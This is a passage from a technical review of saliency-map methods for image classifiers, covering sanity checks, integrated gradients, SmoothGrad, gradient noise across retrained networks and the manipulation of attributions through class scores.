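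|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.39, 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.433, 0.567 | 0.425, 0.575 |

The two results start as opposites but are nearly the same after four layers. The matrices for ordinary gradients contain negative weights, so those gradients do not necessarily become similar in this way.

On 200 ImageNet images, Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The SSIM between the two was very close to 1 for the converging methods and 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. The converging methods also gave nearly the same map when several layers had random weights. DeepLIFT was the only method with a modified backward rule that passed. It propagates differences from a baseline and lets positive and negative contributions interact. Guided back-propagation fails for a different reason, which is that its extra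 ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear. Sixt and colleagues cite the analysis by Nie and colleagues on this point.

They suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because most test photographs contain a single object. A map that ignores the class usually marks that object anyway, and if the map looks strange, people can easily blame the network.

### The objection that the test depends on the task

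The same fact about test photographs also creates a problem for the randomisation test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps from a trained and a random network do not necessarily show that the method's maps are independent of the model. On MNIST, the digit is the only thing in the image, so a correct map for the trained network would highlight it. A correct map for a random network might do the same if that network's responses also follow the digit. They call the task a confounder because it affects both what the model learns and which images the researcher tests.

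They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image from a random network. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to classify the added shape and another to classify the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. Plain gradients and guided back-propagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and these maps did not look like those from a random network.

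Another task used pairs of photographs placed together, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from one group of five classes, which included espresso, so the network had to ignore the other photograph. Once the network had been trained to about 77% test accuracy, both methods highlighted only the espresso. With random weights, or with the original ImageNet weights before training on the pairs, the methods highlighted both photographs.

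These results show that guided maps can depend on what a model has learned. But Yona and Greenfeld report no similarity scores and support this only with example maps judged by eye, a kind of evidence that the paper introducing the original tests warned against. Their results are also compatible with partial recovery of the image, because the trained convolutional filters determine which parts of the image appear in the map, and a network trained to ignore baboons may filter them out. The experiments compare maps from different networks, not maps for two classes from the same network, so they do not test the finding that guided maps barely change with the choice of class.

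Yona and Greenfeld conclude more generally that, on suitable tasks, the test may be so easy that it cannot distinguish good methods from bad ones. They accept that nobody should use a method whose maps are independent of the model, but they object to rejecting a method because it failed on one kind of task.

### Versions of the test and vision transformers

Researchers still use the test, but its form varies. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists versions that randomise the whole network at once, one layer at a time, or successive layers from either end. It also lists a version that averages the results over noisy copies of each image. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 and, citing published criticism of the top-down approach, treats the result as one diagnostic among several. *Scaling Vision Models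 Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random and scores the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps, so a map with all its signs reversed would count as unchanged.

Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information between them using a mechanism called attention, need separate tests. They usually contain a smooth function in place of the ReLU, so the guided rule does not apply directly, and many of their maps use attention values alongside or instead of gradients. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised a small transformer's attention layers from the top down and reports that its attention-based maps broke down. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) compared its own transformer's maps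 before and after randomisation and found that rank correlations were low, although ordinary (Pearson) correlations were higher. Both papers tested methods they were proposing, so their results provide little evidence about how existing methods perform on transformers.

The most useful transformer result shows that a pass or failure means little unless the similarity measure is named. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that a map built into the model kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, which suggests that it barely changed. But the rank correlation between its patches became negative, and the top 10% of patches before and after overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Integrated gradients had a lower cosine similarity, 0.628, but the built-in map's higher score did not mean that it had kept its ranking. Cosine similarity can be misleading for smooth maps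 without negative values, because two nearly even maps score high whatever their rankings. For example, the maps (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) rank their pixels in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.987.

### What passing leaves open

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program could seed a random number generator with the model's weights and print the noise as a map. The map would explain nothing, but it would pass every test that randomises weights, because changing one weight would change the whole map. Plain gradients are not arbitrary in this way, because they are exact derivatives. But their sensitivity to the class is weak evidence that they mark useful features, since Nie and colleagues found large differences between the gradient maps of different classes even in an untrained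 VGG-16.

Grad-CAM is a more realistic example. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau note that it passes the 2018 tests, but show that it can highlight pixels that have no effect on the score. They built a version of VGG-16 in which the weights from the lower part of the last convolutional layer are permanently zero, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, cannot influence any class score. The network still worked reasonably well. Its top five predictions included the right label for 87.0% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

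The plain gradient in that strip is zero. Grad-CAM can be positive there because it uses one averaged weight for an entire channel. Suppose a channel has two positions, with an activation of 1 at the top and 3 at the bottom. If the score is 4 times the top activation, the derivatives are 4 and 0, so the channel's weight is their average, 2. Grad-CAM assigns 2 to the top and 6 to the bottom, even though the bottom has no effect on the score. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each activation by its own derivative before adding the channels, assigns 4 to the top and 0 to the bottom.

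To measure the error, Taimeskhanov and colleagues made images with one object in the usable part and another in the strip. They scored each map by its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared values) within the strip, as a percentage of its L2 norm over the whole image. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7 on one set of images and 21.6 on the other, and HiResCAM scored 0.0 on both. A perfectly even map would score about 49, so Grad-CAM favoured the usable part but still visibly highlighted the strip. The paper's theorem, which predicts such values, covers only a simple network at initialisation, so the evidence for trained networks comes from this experiment. Averaging Grad-CAM maps over a class would not remove the error, because the maps have no negative values to cancel it.

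A map can also respond to the model's weights without distinguishing between classes. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested Grad-CAM and four related methods for this problem on four networks. They used 1,000 images per dataset, keeping only those the network classified correctly. For each image, they made one map for the network's first-choice class and another for its second-choice class, then compared the brightest 5% of pixels in the two maps. A method passed on a network if the median overlap was significantly below 50%.

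Williamson and colleagues say that most of the methods fail to distinguish between classes. In their main results for networks trained on ImageNet, half of the 20 combinations of method and network failed. Each of the five methods failed on at least one network. Four failed on ResNet and four on VGG. None failed on DenseNet when the maps came from its last convolution, but four did when Williamson and colleagues used its final normalisation layer instead.

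High overlap can be correct. A network's top two predictions are often similar, such as a green lizard and an American chameleon, and the same pixels may be good evidence for both. A method that showed this accurately would fail the test. The researchers' own method, CASE, reduces the overlap by removing the part of the gradient that a class shares with the classes the network most often confuses it with. CASE passed on all four networks. But when the researchers masked each method's brightest pixels on ResNet, the network's confidence fell by an average of 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, a difference that was not statistically significant.

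## Saturation and noise in the gradient of one image

The exact derivatives from an ordinary backward pass can be a poor guide to what matters in an image. Under saturation, a feature that contributes to the score gets a derivative near zero because the score has levelled off. Noise gives large derivatives to pixels that hardly affect the score when changed by a visible amount. Researchers proposed integrated gradients for saturation and SmoothGrad for noise, but neither does much about the other problem.

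### Saturation and integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate saturation with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The score rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0. This correctly reflects that a small change in x has no effect there, but it is misleading as a measure of x's contribution, because the score would be 0 if x were 0. Gradient times input, DeconvNet and guided back-propagation also give 0.

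Sundararajan and colleagues argue that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and get different scores, that feature should receive some credit. They call this requirement "sensitivity", although it concerns contributions rather than derivatives. Taking the gradient of the class score instead of the softmax probability avoids one cause of saturation, but ReLUs inside the network can still create flat regions, as the example shows.

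Integrated gradients looks at the gradient along the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. For input feature i, the attribution is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average derivative along the line. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full score.

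The method's attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from the chain rule. At each point on the line, the output changes with α at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of the derivative for that feature times the feature's total change. Integrating that rate gives the total change in the output.

A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over a finite number of steps. With five steps, the program in the example takes the gradient at inputs of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, and the attribution comes out at 0.8 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5% of the right value. They advise checking the sum and adding steps if it is off.

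DeepLIFT and LRP also avoid flat regions by taking large steps instead of derivatives. But they take those steps layer by layer, and the chain rule does not hold for finite steps, so they can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Integrated gradients gives both networks the same attributions because it depends only on the function's derivatives.

### How the baseline and the path change the answer

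In the one-input example, a baseline of 0.5 gives x an attribution of 0.5, and a baseline of 1 gives it 0. Both are correct, because the method attributes the difference between the score at x and the score at the baseline x′, which depends on the baseline chosen.

The path also matters when there are two or more inputs. The network from the earlier section, S = 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4) − ReLU(x₂), has a score of 10 at (4, 1). On the straight line from (0, 0), the second ReLU turns on 80% of the way along. The gradient is (3, −4) before that point and (5, −2) after it, so its average over the line is (3.4, −3.6). Multiplying these components by the distances of 4 and 1 gives 13.6 and −3.6.

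| Baseline and path to (4, 1) | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From (0, 0) in a straight line | 13.6 | −3.6 | 10 |
| From (0, 0), changing x₁ first | 12 | −2 | 10 |
| From (0, 0), changing x₂ first | 11 | −1 | 10 |
| From (1, 1) in a straight line | 11 | 0 | 11 |

Gradient times input gave 20 and −2 here, leaving out a bias contribution of −8. The straight line from (0, 0) in effect assigns −6.4 of that bias to x₁ and −1.6 to x₂. The other two paths from (0, 0) divide the bias differently, but all three satisfy completeness.

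The Shapley–Shubik method from economics, which is related to the Shapley values discussed earlier, averages each input's credit over every order in which the inputs could change. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), it credits each input with 0.5. Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is smaller all along the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these results seems "somewhat subjective". They favour the straight line partly for practical reasons. One ordering of the 10,000 pixels in a 100 by 100 image takes 10,000 calls to the network, and the partly replaced images along the way may look unlike anything in the training data.

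They also argue from axioms that the straight line is the natural choice because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to inputs with identical roles and values. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove four replacement results, each using a different set of axioms to single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. These results make the method less arbitrary for someone who accepts the axioms, but they don't determine which baseline to use.

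For images, the usual baseline is black. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no visible signal. Both properties matter because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope to score zero for "elephant", and the attributions would then partly reflect that alteration. An image of random noise also contains no objects, but they say a black baseline may show edges more cleanly.

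With a black baseline, though, black pixels can't receive credit, just as pixels coded as 0 can't in gradient times input. With a white baseline, the same is true of white pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists other common choices, including the average image, a blurred copy of the image and samples from the training data. Some variants also change the path, for example by gradually sharpening a blurred image. An integrated gradients map is hard to interpret unless its baseline and path are stated.

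The evidence that integrated gradients works well on photographs is mostly visual. Sundararajan and colleagues compared it with gradient times input on an ImageNet classifier and judged that it picked out more distinctive features. They turned to axioms because none of the empirical tests they considered could separate errors caused by the altered test images, the model and the attribution method. Their criticism of the tests is fair, but satisfying axioms doesn't show that a particular map is useful.

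### Why nearby images can have different gradients

The function f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x) shows how an exact derivative can be noisy. The function stays within 0.01 of the line y = x, so its graph would look straight. But its derivative, 1 + 10·cos(1000x), oscillates between −9 and 11. It falls from 11 to −9 as x increases from 0 to about 0.003.

Smilkov and colleagues found similar behaviour in an image classifier. They gradually changed a photograph into a slightly altered copy that looked identical, and tracked the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. The gradient can jump wherever a small change in the image turns a ReLU on or off. These fluctuations occur within one fixed network, unlike the variation between networks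 trained from different random starting weights.

Gradients can become noisier as networks get deeper. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied networks with random weights, a single number as input and 200 ReLUs per hidden layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient behaved like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which knowing one value barely helps predict the next.

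They explain this by counting paths through the network. A path from input to output contributes to the gradient only if every ReLU along it is on. They assume that each of two typical inputs turns on half the units in a layer, and that a quarter of the units are on for both. Half the units that are on for one input are then off for the other, so each layer halves the fraction of paths the two inputs share. After L layers, the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2ᴸ, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

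Residual networks preserve more of the correlation because their skip connections carry a layer's input past it unchanged. Without batch normalisation, the correlation falls as (3/4)ᴸ, which is still 0.06 after ten layers. With batch normalisation and layers scaled by 0.1, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 even at 100 layers.

These results support the idea that gradients can vary rapidly from one input to another, but they don't prove that shattering causes the grain in a saliency map. The analysis covers untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. Two nearly identical photographs also activate most of the same ReLUs, so the rate for typical pairs overstates how much their gradients differ. And the theorem concerns gradients at two inputs, while the grain is a difference between neighbouring pixels in one image's map.

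### Grid patterns from striding and pooling

Some of the grain is a regular pattern created by strided convolutions. A convolution with a stride of 2 moves its kernel two pixels at a time, so some pixels fall under more kernel positions than others. Suppose a one-dimensional kernel has weights (1, 1, 1) and every output has a backward signal of 1. Away from the edges, every second pixel falls under two kernel positions and the rest fall under one, so the gradient alternates between 2 and 1. In two dimensions, the same arrangement gives gradients of 4, 2 and 1 in a repeating grid. Because the pattern comes from the kernel size and stride, it would appear even over a blank image.

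Max-pooling also produces uneven gradients, because it passes the signal back to only one position in each window, whereas average pooling divides the signal equally. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gradient's strength lay in fine detail at each layer of ResNet50. This share jumped at every max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so training alone can't explain it. When they replaced max-pooling with average pooling, the gradients contained much less fine detail. Their tests on VGG16 gave similar results.

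Wang and colleagues describe another hypothesis, that irrelevant features cause noise by passing through ReLUs with small positive values. A method called RectGrad is based on this hypothesis. It passes a signal back through a ReLU only if the signal multiplied by the unit's output exceeds a threshold. Like guided back-propagation, it does not compute the exact derivative.

### SmoothGrad as the gradient of a blurred score

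SmoothGrad keeps the ordinary backward rule but averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇S(x + εᵢ)

Each εᵢ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noise width. Smilkov and colleagues proposed the method as an approximation to a local average of the gradient. The exact average has a simple meaning. If S_σ(x) is the average of S(x + ε) over all possible noise, then differentiating inside the average gives

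∇S_σ(x) = average of ∇S(x + ε)

S_σ is a blurred version of the score that gives each image the weighted average score of the images around it. The photograph itself is not blurred. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, prove that the sample average is an unbiased estimate of the blurred score's gradient and converges to it as n grows. More samples therefore reduce random error, but the noise width determines which function the map describes.

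For the rippled line, the exact smoothed derivative is

1 + 10·e^(−(1000σ)²/2)·cos(1000x)

| Noise width σ | Range of the smoothed derivative |
|---|---|
| 0 | −9 to 11 |
| 0.001 | −5.1 to 7.1 |
| 0.002 | −0.4 to 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 everywhere |

At a width of 0.01, the noise covers several whole ripples and the exact average is almost exactly 1. A sample average is less precise, because the individual derivatives still range from −9 to 11, with a standard deviation of about 7. With 50 samples, the typical error is 1, as large as the slope, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 5,000 samples. At a width of 0.001, no number of samples would help, because the smoothed function still has a ripple.

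Smilkov and colleagues chose their settings by looking at maps. A noise width of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well for photographs, though the best width varied from image to image. They saw little change beyond 50 samples. In 200 randomly selected images, they found SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than maps from plain gradients or integrated gradients, especially when the object had a uniform background. However, a viewer can't tell from a map whether the blurred score is a fair substitute for the original.

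Noise this wide can also push pixels outside their valid range. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adding Gaussian noise to a pure white pixel takes it above 1 half the time. The network still returns a score for such an image, but it wasn't trained on images like this, so the score may be unreliable. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range samples add noise of their own to SmoothGrad maps and estimates their proportion at up to 12.62%. Its method adapts the sampling to reduce this proportion.

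SmoothGrad does little for saturation unless the noise reaches the sloping part of the function. In the earlier example at x = 2, the smoothed derivative equals the share of noisy copies that fall below 1, which is practically zero at a noise width of 0.1 and 2.3% at a width of 0.5. SmoothGrad also can't remove a grid caused by striding, because the grid stays in the same place in every noisy copy. Averaging over different images would keep the grid for the same reason.

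### Averaging magnitudes or squares

The ripple disappears from the average because its positive and negative derivatives cancel. They can't cancel if a program takes the magnitude or square of each derivative before averaging. For the rippled line at a width of 0.01, the average magnitude is about 6.40 and the average square is 51. If the underlying line were flat, these values would be 6.37 and 50, and the signed average would fall from 1 to 0. The signed average would therefore clearly separate a feature with a steady effect from one with none, while the other two averages would barely differ.

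The average of the squared gradient equals the square of the average gradient plus the variance. In the example, this is 1 + 50, so nearly all of it comes from fluctuations in the gradient. Taking the magnitude after averaging, as in an ordinary SmoothGrad heat map, removes only the sign of the average.

Squared maps nevertheless do well in some tests. Muzellec and colleagues scored methods on 1,280 ImageNet photographs by removing or inserting pixels in order of their attributions and recording how quickly the probability changed. On ResNet50, plain gradients scored 0.18 and SmoothGrad 0.23, where higher is better. SquareGrad, which averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both scored 0.36. One possible explanation is that gradients fluctuate most on the object, so the size of the fluctuation would help locate it even though it gives no steady direction of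 influence. The test can't confirm this because it measures only whether the ranking finds pixels whose removal lowers the probability.

### Whether the noise is an error

Smilkov and colleagues left open whether noisy maps faithfully describe the network, since the scattered pixels might be central to its decisions. Researchers have since defended opposite answers.

Muzellec and colleagues treat most of the fine detail in the gradient as an error. They removed it and checked how well the remaining gradient predicted the score of a slightly altered image, using the approximation f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε·∇f(x). The predictions were almost as accurate as with the full gradient, but replacing the gradient with zeros, shuffled values or random noise made them much worse. They concluded that the removed detail carried little information and developed FORGrad, which filters the gradient at a cut-off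 chosen for each network and method. FORGrad raised the pixel-removal score of plain gradients from 0.18 to 0.28 and that of SmoothGrad from 0.23 to 0.37.

The improvement in these scores is weaker evidence than the prediction test. Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off to maximise the same score, though on different images. Removing pixels in coherent patches may also damage an object more than removing scattered pixels, which would favour smooth maps regardless of what the network uses. On a second measure, μFidelity, filtering barely changed the score for plain gradients, from 0.40 to 0.39. Muzellec and colleagues discount μFidelity because it gives higher scores to random maps with more fine detail, so the two measures may be biased in opposite directions.

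Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the noise reflects a real property of the network, its reliance on sharp changes in the score. Their main experiment replaced the ReLU with softplus, a smooth version:

softplus(x) = (1/β)·ln(1 + e^(βx))

As β grows, softplus approaches the ReLU and its corner becomes sharper. Networks with otherwise identical architectures had grainier gradients on four image datasets when trained with larger β. This is good evidence that the ReLU's sharp corner contributes to the grain. It is less certain that the general theorem describes real networks, because it relies on an idealised analysis and assumes that neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

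The rippled line suggests that both sides can be right, but about different sizes of change. From x = 0, a step of 0.001 raises the function by 0.0094. The exact gradient of 11 predicts a rise of 0.011, which is much closer than the 0.001 predicted by the smoothed slope of 1. A step of 0.1 raises the function by 0.095, and here the smoothed slope's prediction of 0.1 is much closer than the exact gradient's 1.1. The ripple matters when studying tiny changes, such as those an attacker might make, but is noise when measuring the effect of a visible change.

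This explanation doesn't cover all of the grain. A checkerboard in an untrained network's map is also a true feature of its derivatives, since the score really is more sensitive to some pixel positions than others, but it doesn't reflect anything the network learned. A map can therefore be faithful to the network's function without showing learned evidence.

### The cost of smoothing

Mehrpanah and colleagues also tried to measure how far smoothing takes an explanation from the original function. They treat a method such as SmoothGrad as explaining a surrogate, which for SmoothGrad is the blurred score. They define the "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the gradients of the original function and the surrogate, summed over the data. Many methods never construct their surrogate explicitly, so as a proxy the experiments measure how far a map's expected frequency departs from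 that of the plain gradient. Expected frequency is a weighted average that rises with the amount of fine detail in the map.

The table gives some of their results for a simple convolutional network on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each value is an average over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000.

| Method | Expected frequency, ReLU | Gap, ReLU | Expected frequency, softplus | Gap, softplus |
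|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

SmoothGrad reduces the fine detail in the ReLU network's maps by about a quarter, but has the largest gap in the table. Integrated gradients doesn't reduce the detail at all, which supports treating saturation and noise as separate faults. It averages gradients only along one line, then multiplies the average by the difference between the image and the baseline. On a standard ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, SmoothGrad had a smaller effect, lowering the expected frequency from 0.263 to 0.247.

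A small gap doesn't prove that a map is faithful, because two maps can have equally fine detail in different places. Guided back-propagation had a gap of 0.000 on the softplus network, although its maps generally differ from the gradient. A large gap shows that a method has changed the map's texture, but whether that matters depends on the size of input change the reader cares about.

### Training networks with cleaner gradients

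The softplus network's plain gradient was smoother than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map, and it had no gap because it did not explain a surrogate. Changing the network can therefore give a clean map, but that map describes the new network, so it doesn't help an auditor examining a classifier already in use. Mehrpanah and colleagues also note that softplus networks usually train more slowly, and they stopped training at preset accuracy levels to keep the comparison fair.

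Adding noise to the training images also makes the maps cleaner. Smilkov and colleagues tried this on MNIST and on an ImageNet classifier, and found that applying SmoothGrad afterwards made the maps cleaner still. Adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to fool it, also produces cleaner maps.

In *SaliencyDecor*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026) argue that noisy maps have a different cause, which is that the gradient spreads over all the internal features that carry the same information. Their training method penalises correlation between features. It also masks the 25% of pixels with the smallest gradients and penalises the network if its prediction changes. With ResNet-18 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the method reached 95.12% accuracy, compared with 94.59% for ordinary training and 92.77% for saliency-guided training, an earlier method that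 also masks pixels with low gradients. Removing the correlations through normalisation alone reduced accuracy to 81.40%, so decorrelation by itself doesn't explain the higher accuracy.

The evidence that the new maps are more faithful comes from one masking test on MNIST. Karkehabadi and colleagues removed pixels in order of saliency and measured the area under the accuracy curve, which is smaller when accuracy falls faster. The area was 3,707 for their method, 4,459 for saliency-guided training and 5,353 for ordinary training. But each curve comes from a different network, and a network can lose accuracy faster because it is more sensitive to missing pixels, even if its map is no better. Their method also trains the network to ignore pixels with small gradients, so gradient size is a better guide to importance in that network than in one trained normally.

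## How the map changes when the prediction does not

Two networks can make nearly the same predictions but have very different saliency maps. One network can also give very different maps for two images that look identical. Researchers have produced such differences by retraining a network, adding the same function to all its class scores, recoding the pixels, and deliberately altering an image or a network.

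### Retraining the same network

Training starts from random weights and draws images in random batches. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) measured how much this randomness affects the maps. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on Imagenette. The copies were about equally accurate, with validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each validation image, they compared the part of the gradient common to all copies with the part that varied between them.

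Let μ be the mean gradient over the 30 networks and σ the standard deviation, both computed separately for every input value. The signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over the whole image. For example, if an image had a single pixel and two networks gave it gradients of 3 and −1, the mean would be 1, the standard deviation 2 and the ratio 0.5.

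The average signal-to-noise ratio for ResNet18 was 0.59 on Imagenette and 0.56 on CIFAR-10. Across ResNet18, VGG19 and ResNet101, the averages ranged from 0.44 to 0.59, so the noise was roughly twice as large as the signal. At a ratio of 0.59, the maps of two separately trained networks for the same image would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.26. For one photograph of a golf ball, the area marked on a single network's map barely overlapped with the area marked on the average map. Woerl and colleagues picked such examples by hand for their variability, so they illustrate how large the differences can get rather than their usual size.

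An accelerated training schedule might have caused the noise, so they also trained 30 networks with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The signal-to-noise ratio was 0.79, which they call similar to the result with the accelerated schedule, although it is a third higher. The noise still exceeded the signal. In another test, they gave every copy the same starting weights. This raised the ratio only from 0.694 to 0.830, so the noise was still 1.20 times the signal. Despite the paper's title, most of the noise seems to come from randomness later in training, such as the choice of batches.

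The network's design also affects the ratio. On Fashion MNIST, Woerl and colleagues trained 20 networks for each combination of one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 filters. The ratio rose roughly with the square root of the number of filters, which they attribute to averaging over parallel paths through the network. It fell as they added layers, and dropped sharply when they added ReLUs or max-pooling. The simplest linear networks, whose training problem has no separate local minima, had by far the best ratios. This suggests that deeper networks reach different solutions, though amplified small numerical errors could also explain the results.

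Other attribution methods have the same problem:

| Method | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Imagenette | Range over three architectures and both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.44–0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.58–0.74 |
| SmoothGrad, applied to integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.88 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.45–0.98 |
| LIME | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.00 |
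| SHAP, which estimates Shapley values | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.25–0.42 |
| Grad-CAM at a middle layer | 1.11 | 1.17 | 0.61–1.25 |
| Grad-CAM at the last layer | 1.59 | 2.36 | 0.82–3.17 |

SmoothGrad's modest results make sense, because it averages over nearby images within one network and the variation here is between networks. Grad-CAM's ratios look much better but may not be comparable with the others, because standard Grad-CAM maps have no negative values and so can't cancel when averaged. If 30 networks produced maps of random Gaussian magnitudes, with no agreement about location, the ratio would still be about 1.3. For signed maps, 30 unrelated networks would give about 0.18, because their average would not be exactly zero. SHAP's lowest value, 0.25, is not far above that.

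Averaging the maps of n separately trained networks keeps the signal and divides the noise by √n. Thirty networks should therefore raise the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5 times and 50 networks about 7 times, although Woerl and colleagues calculated these gains from the formula and did not measure them. Averaging thirty ResNet18 maps, each with a ratio of 0.59, would give a ratio of about 3.2. This requires training 30 networks instead of one, and the average still includes any effects of the architecture and training settings the networks share.

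The averaged map describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which is useful to a scientist studying the data. An auditor needs to know about the one network in use, so the averaged map doesn't help. For the auditor, the variation between networks isn't an error, since each gradient is exact for its own network. Averaging one network's maps over many images is a different operation, and it can't remove a quirk that appears in all of them.

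### Adding the same function to every score

Retraining changes the predictions at least slightly. Adding the same function to every class score, as noted earlier, leaves the probabilities exactly as they were. Suppose two classes have scores x₁ and −x₁. Adding 5x₂ to both gives the following:

| Quantity | Gradient before | Gradient after |
|---|---|---|
| First class score | (1, 0) | (1, 5) |
| Second class score | (−1, 0) | (−1, 5) |
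| First score minus second | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The map of the first score now shows x₂ as the most important input, although x₂ has no effect on any probability. The gradient of the difference stays the same.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the function added to every class score can be anything, so a score's gradient can take any form without changing the classifier's decisions. They conclude that a single score and its gradient are meaningless on their own. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends only on the probabilities, so it does not penalize an irrelevant shared function.

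*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19. After an alteration that left the probabilities unchanged, heat maps based on class scores tended to highlight the upper left corner whatever the image showed, while heat maps based on probabilities stayed the same.

With more than two classes, subtracting the average of all the class scores before differentiating also removes the shared function, without the need to choose a particular rival class. In the example, the average score after the change is 5x₂, and subtracting its gradient from (1, 5) gives (1, 0).

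These remedies work only against a function that is identical for every class. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a rapid, tiny ripple to the training loss, which has the same effect as the ripple in the previous section's example. The gradient of the loss can therefore be misleading too, but this requires a very irregular function, while a function shared by all classes can be smooth.

If gradients can be arbitrary, the recognisable structure in those of ordinary networks needs explaining. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that each class score acts as an implicit model of what images of that class look like. If the probability density of image x within class c is proportional to exp(S_c(x)), the gradient of the score is the gradient of the log density. The map then shows which changes would make the image more typical of the class, not what distinguishes the class from other classes.

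To test this, they trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-100 with an extra term that brought the implicit density closer to the real data or pushed it further away. A third network had a penalty on large gradients instead. They replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients and measured how much accuracy remained. Maps from the network with the closer density did better on this test than the ordinary network's maps, and those from the network with the more distant density did worst. Maps from the better networks also identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels more reliably than its own gradient did.

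This supports a link between image structure and useful maps, but it does not establish that density is the cause. The gradient penalty worked about as well, although it does not train a density model. An independent classifier recognised 80.1% of the images generated by maximising the gradient-penalty network's class scores, 72.8% of those from the density-trained network and 59.5% of those from the ordinary network. Smoother gradients might therefore explain much of the improvement. Density training improved the maps but reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%.

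### Recoding the pixels

A program can store a black pixel as 0 and a white one as 1, or use −1 and 0 instead. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested whether this choice affects the maps. They trained a network on handwritten digits in the 0-to-1 code, then made a second network for the −1-to-0 code that differed only in the biases of its first layer.

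If the recoding adds a constant m to the input x, a first-layer unit with weights w and bias b needs a new bias of b − w·m. The unit then computes

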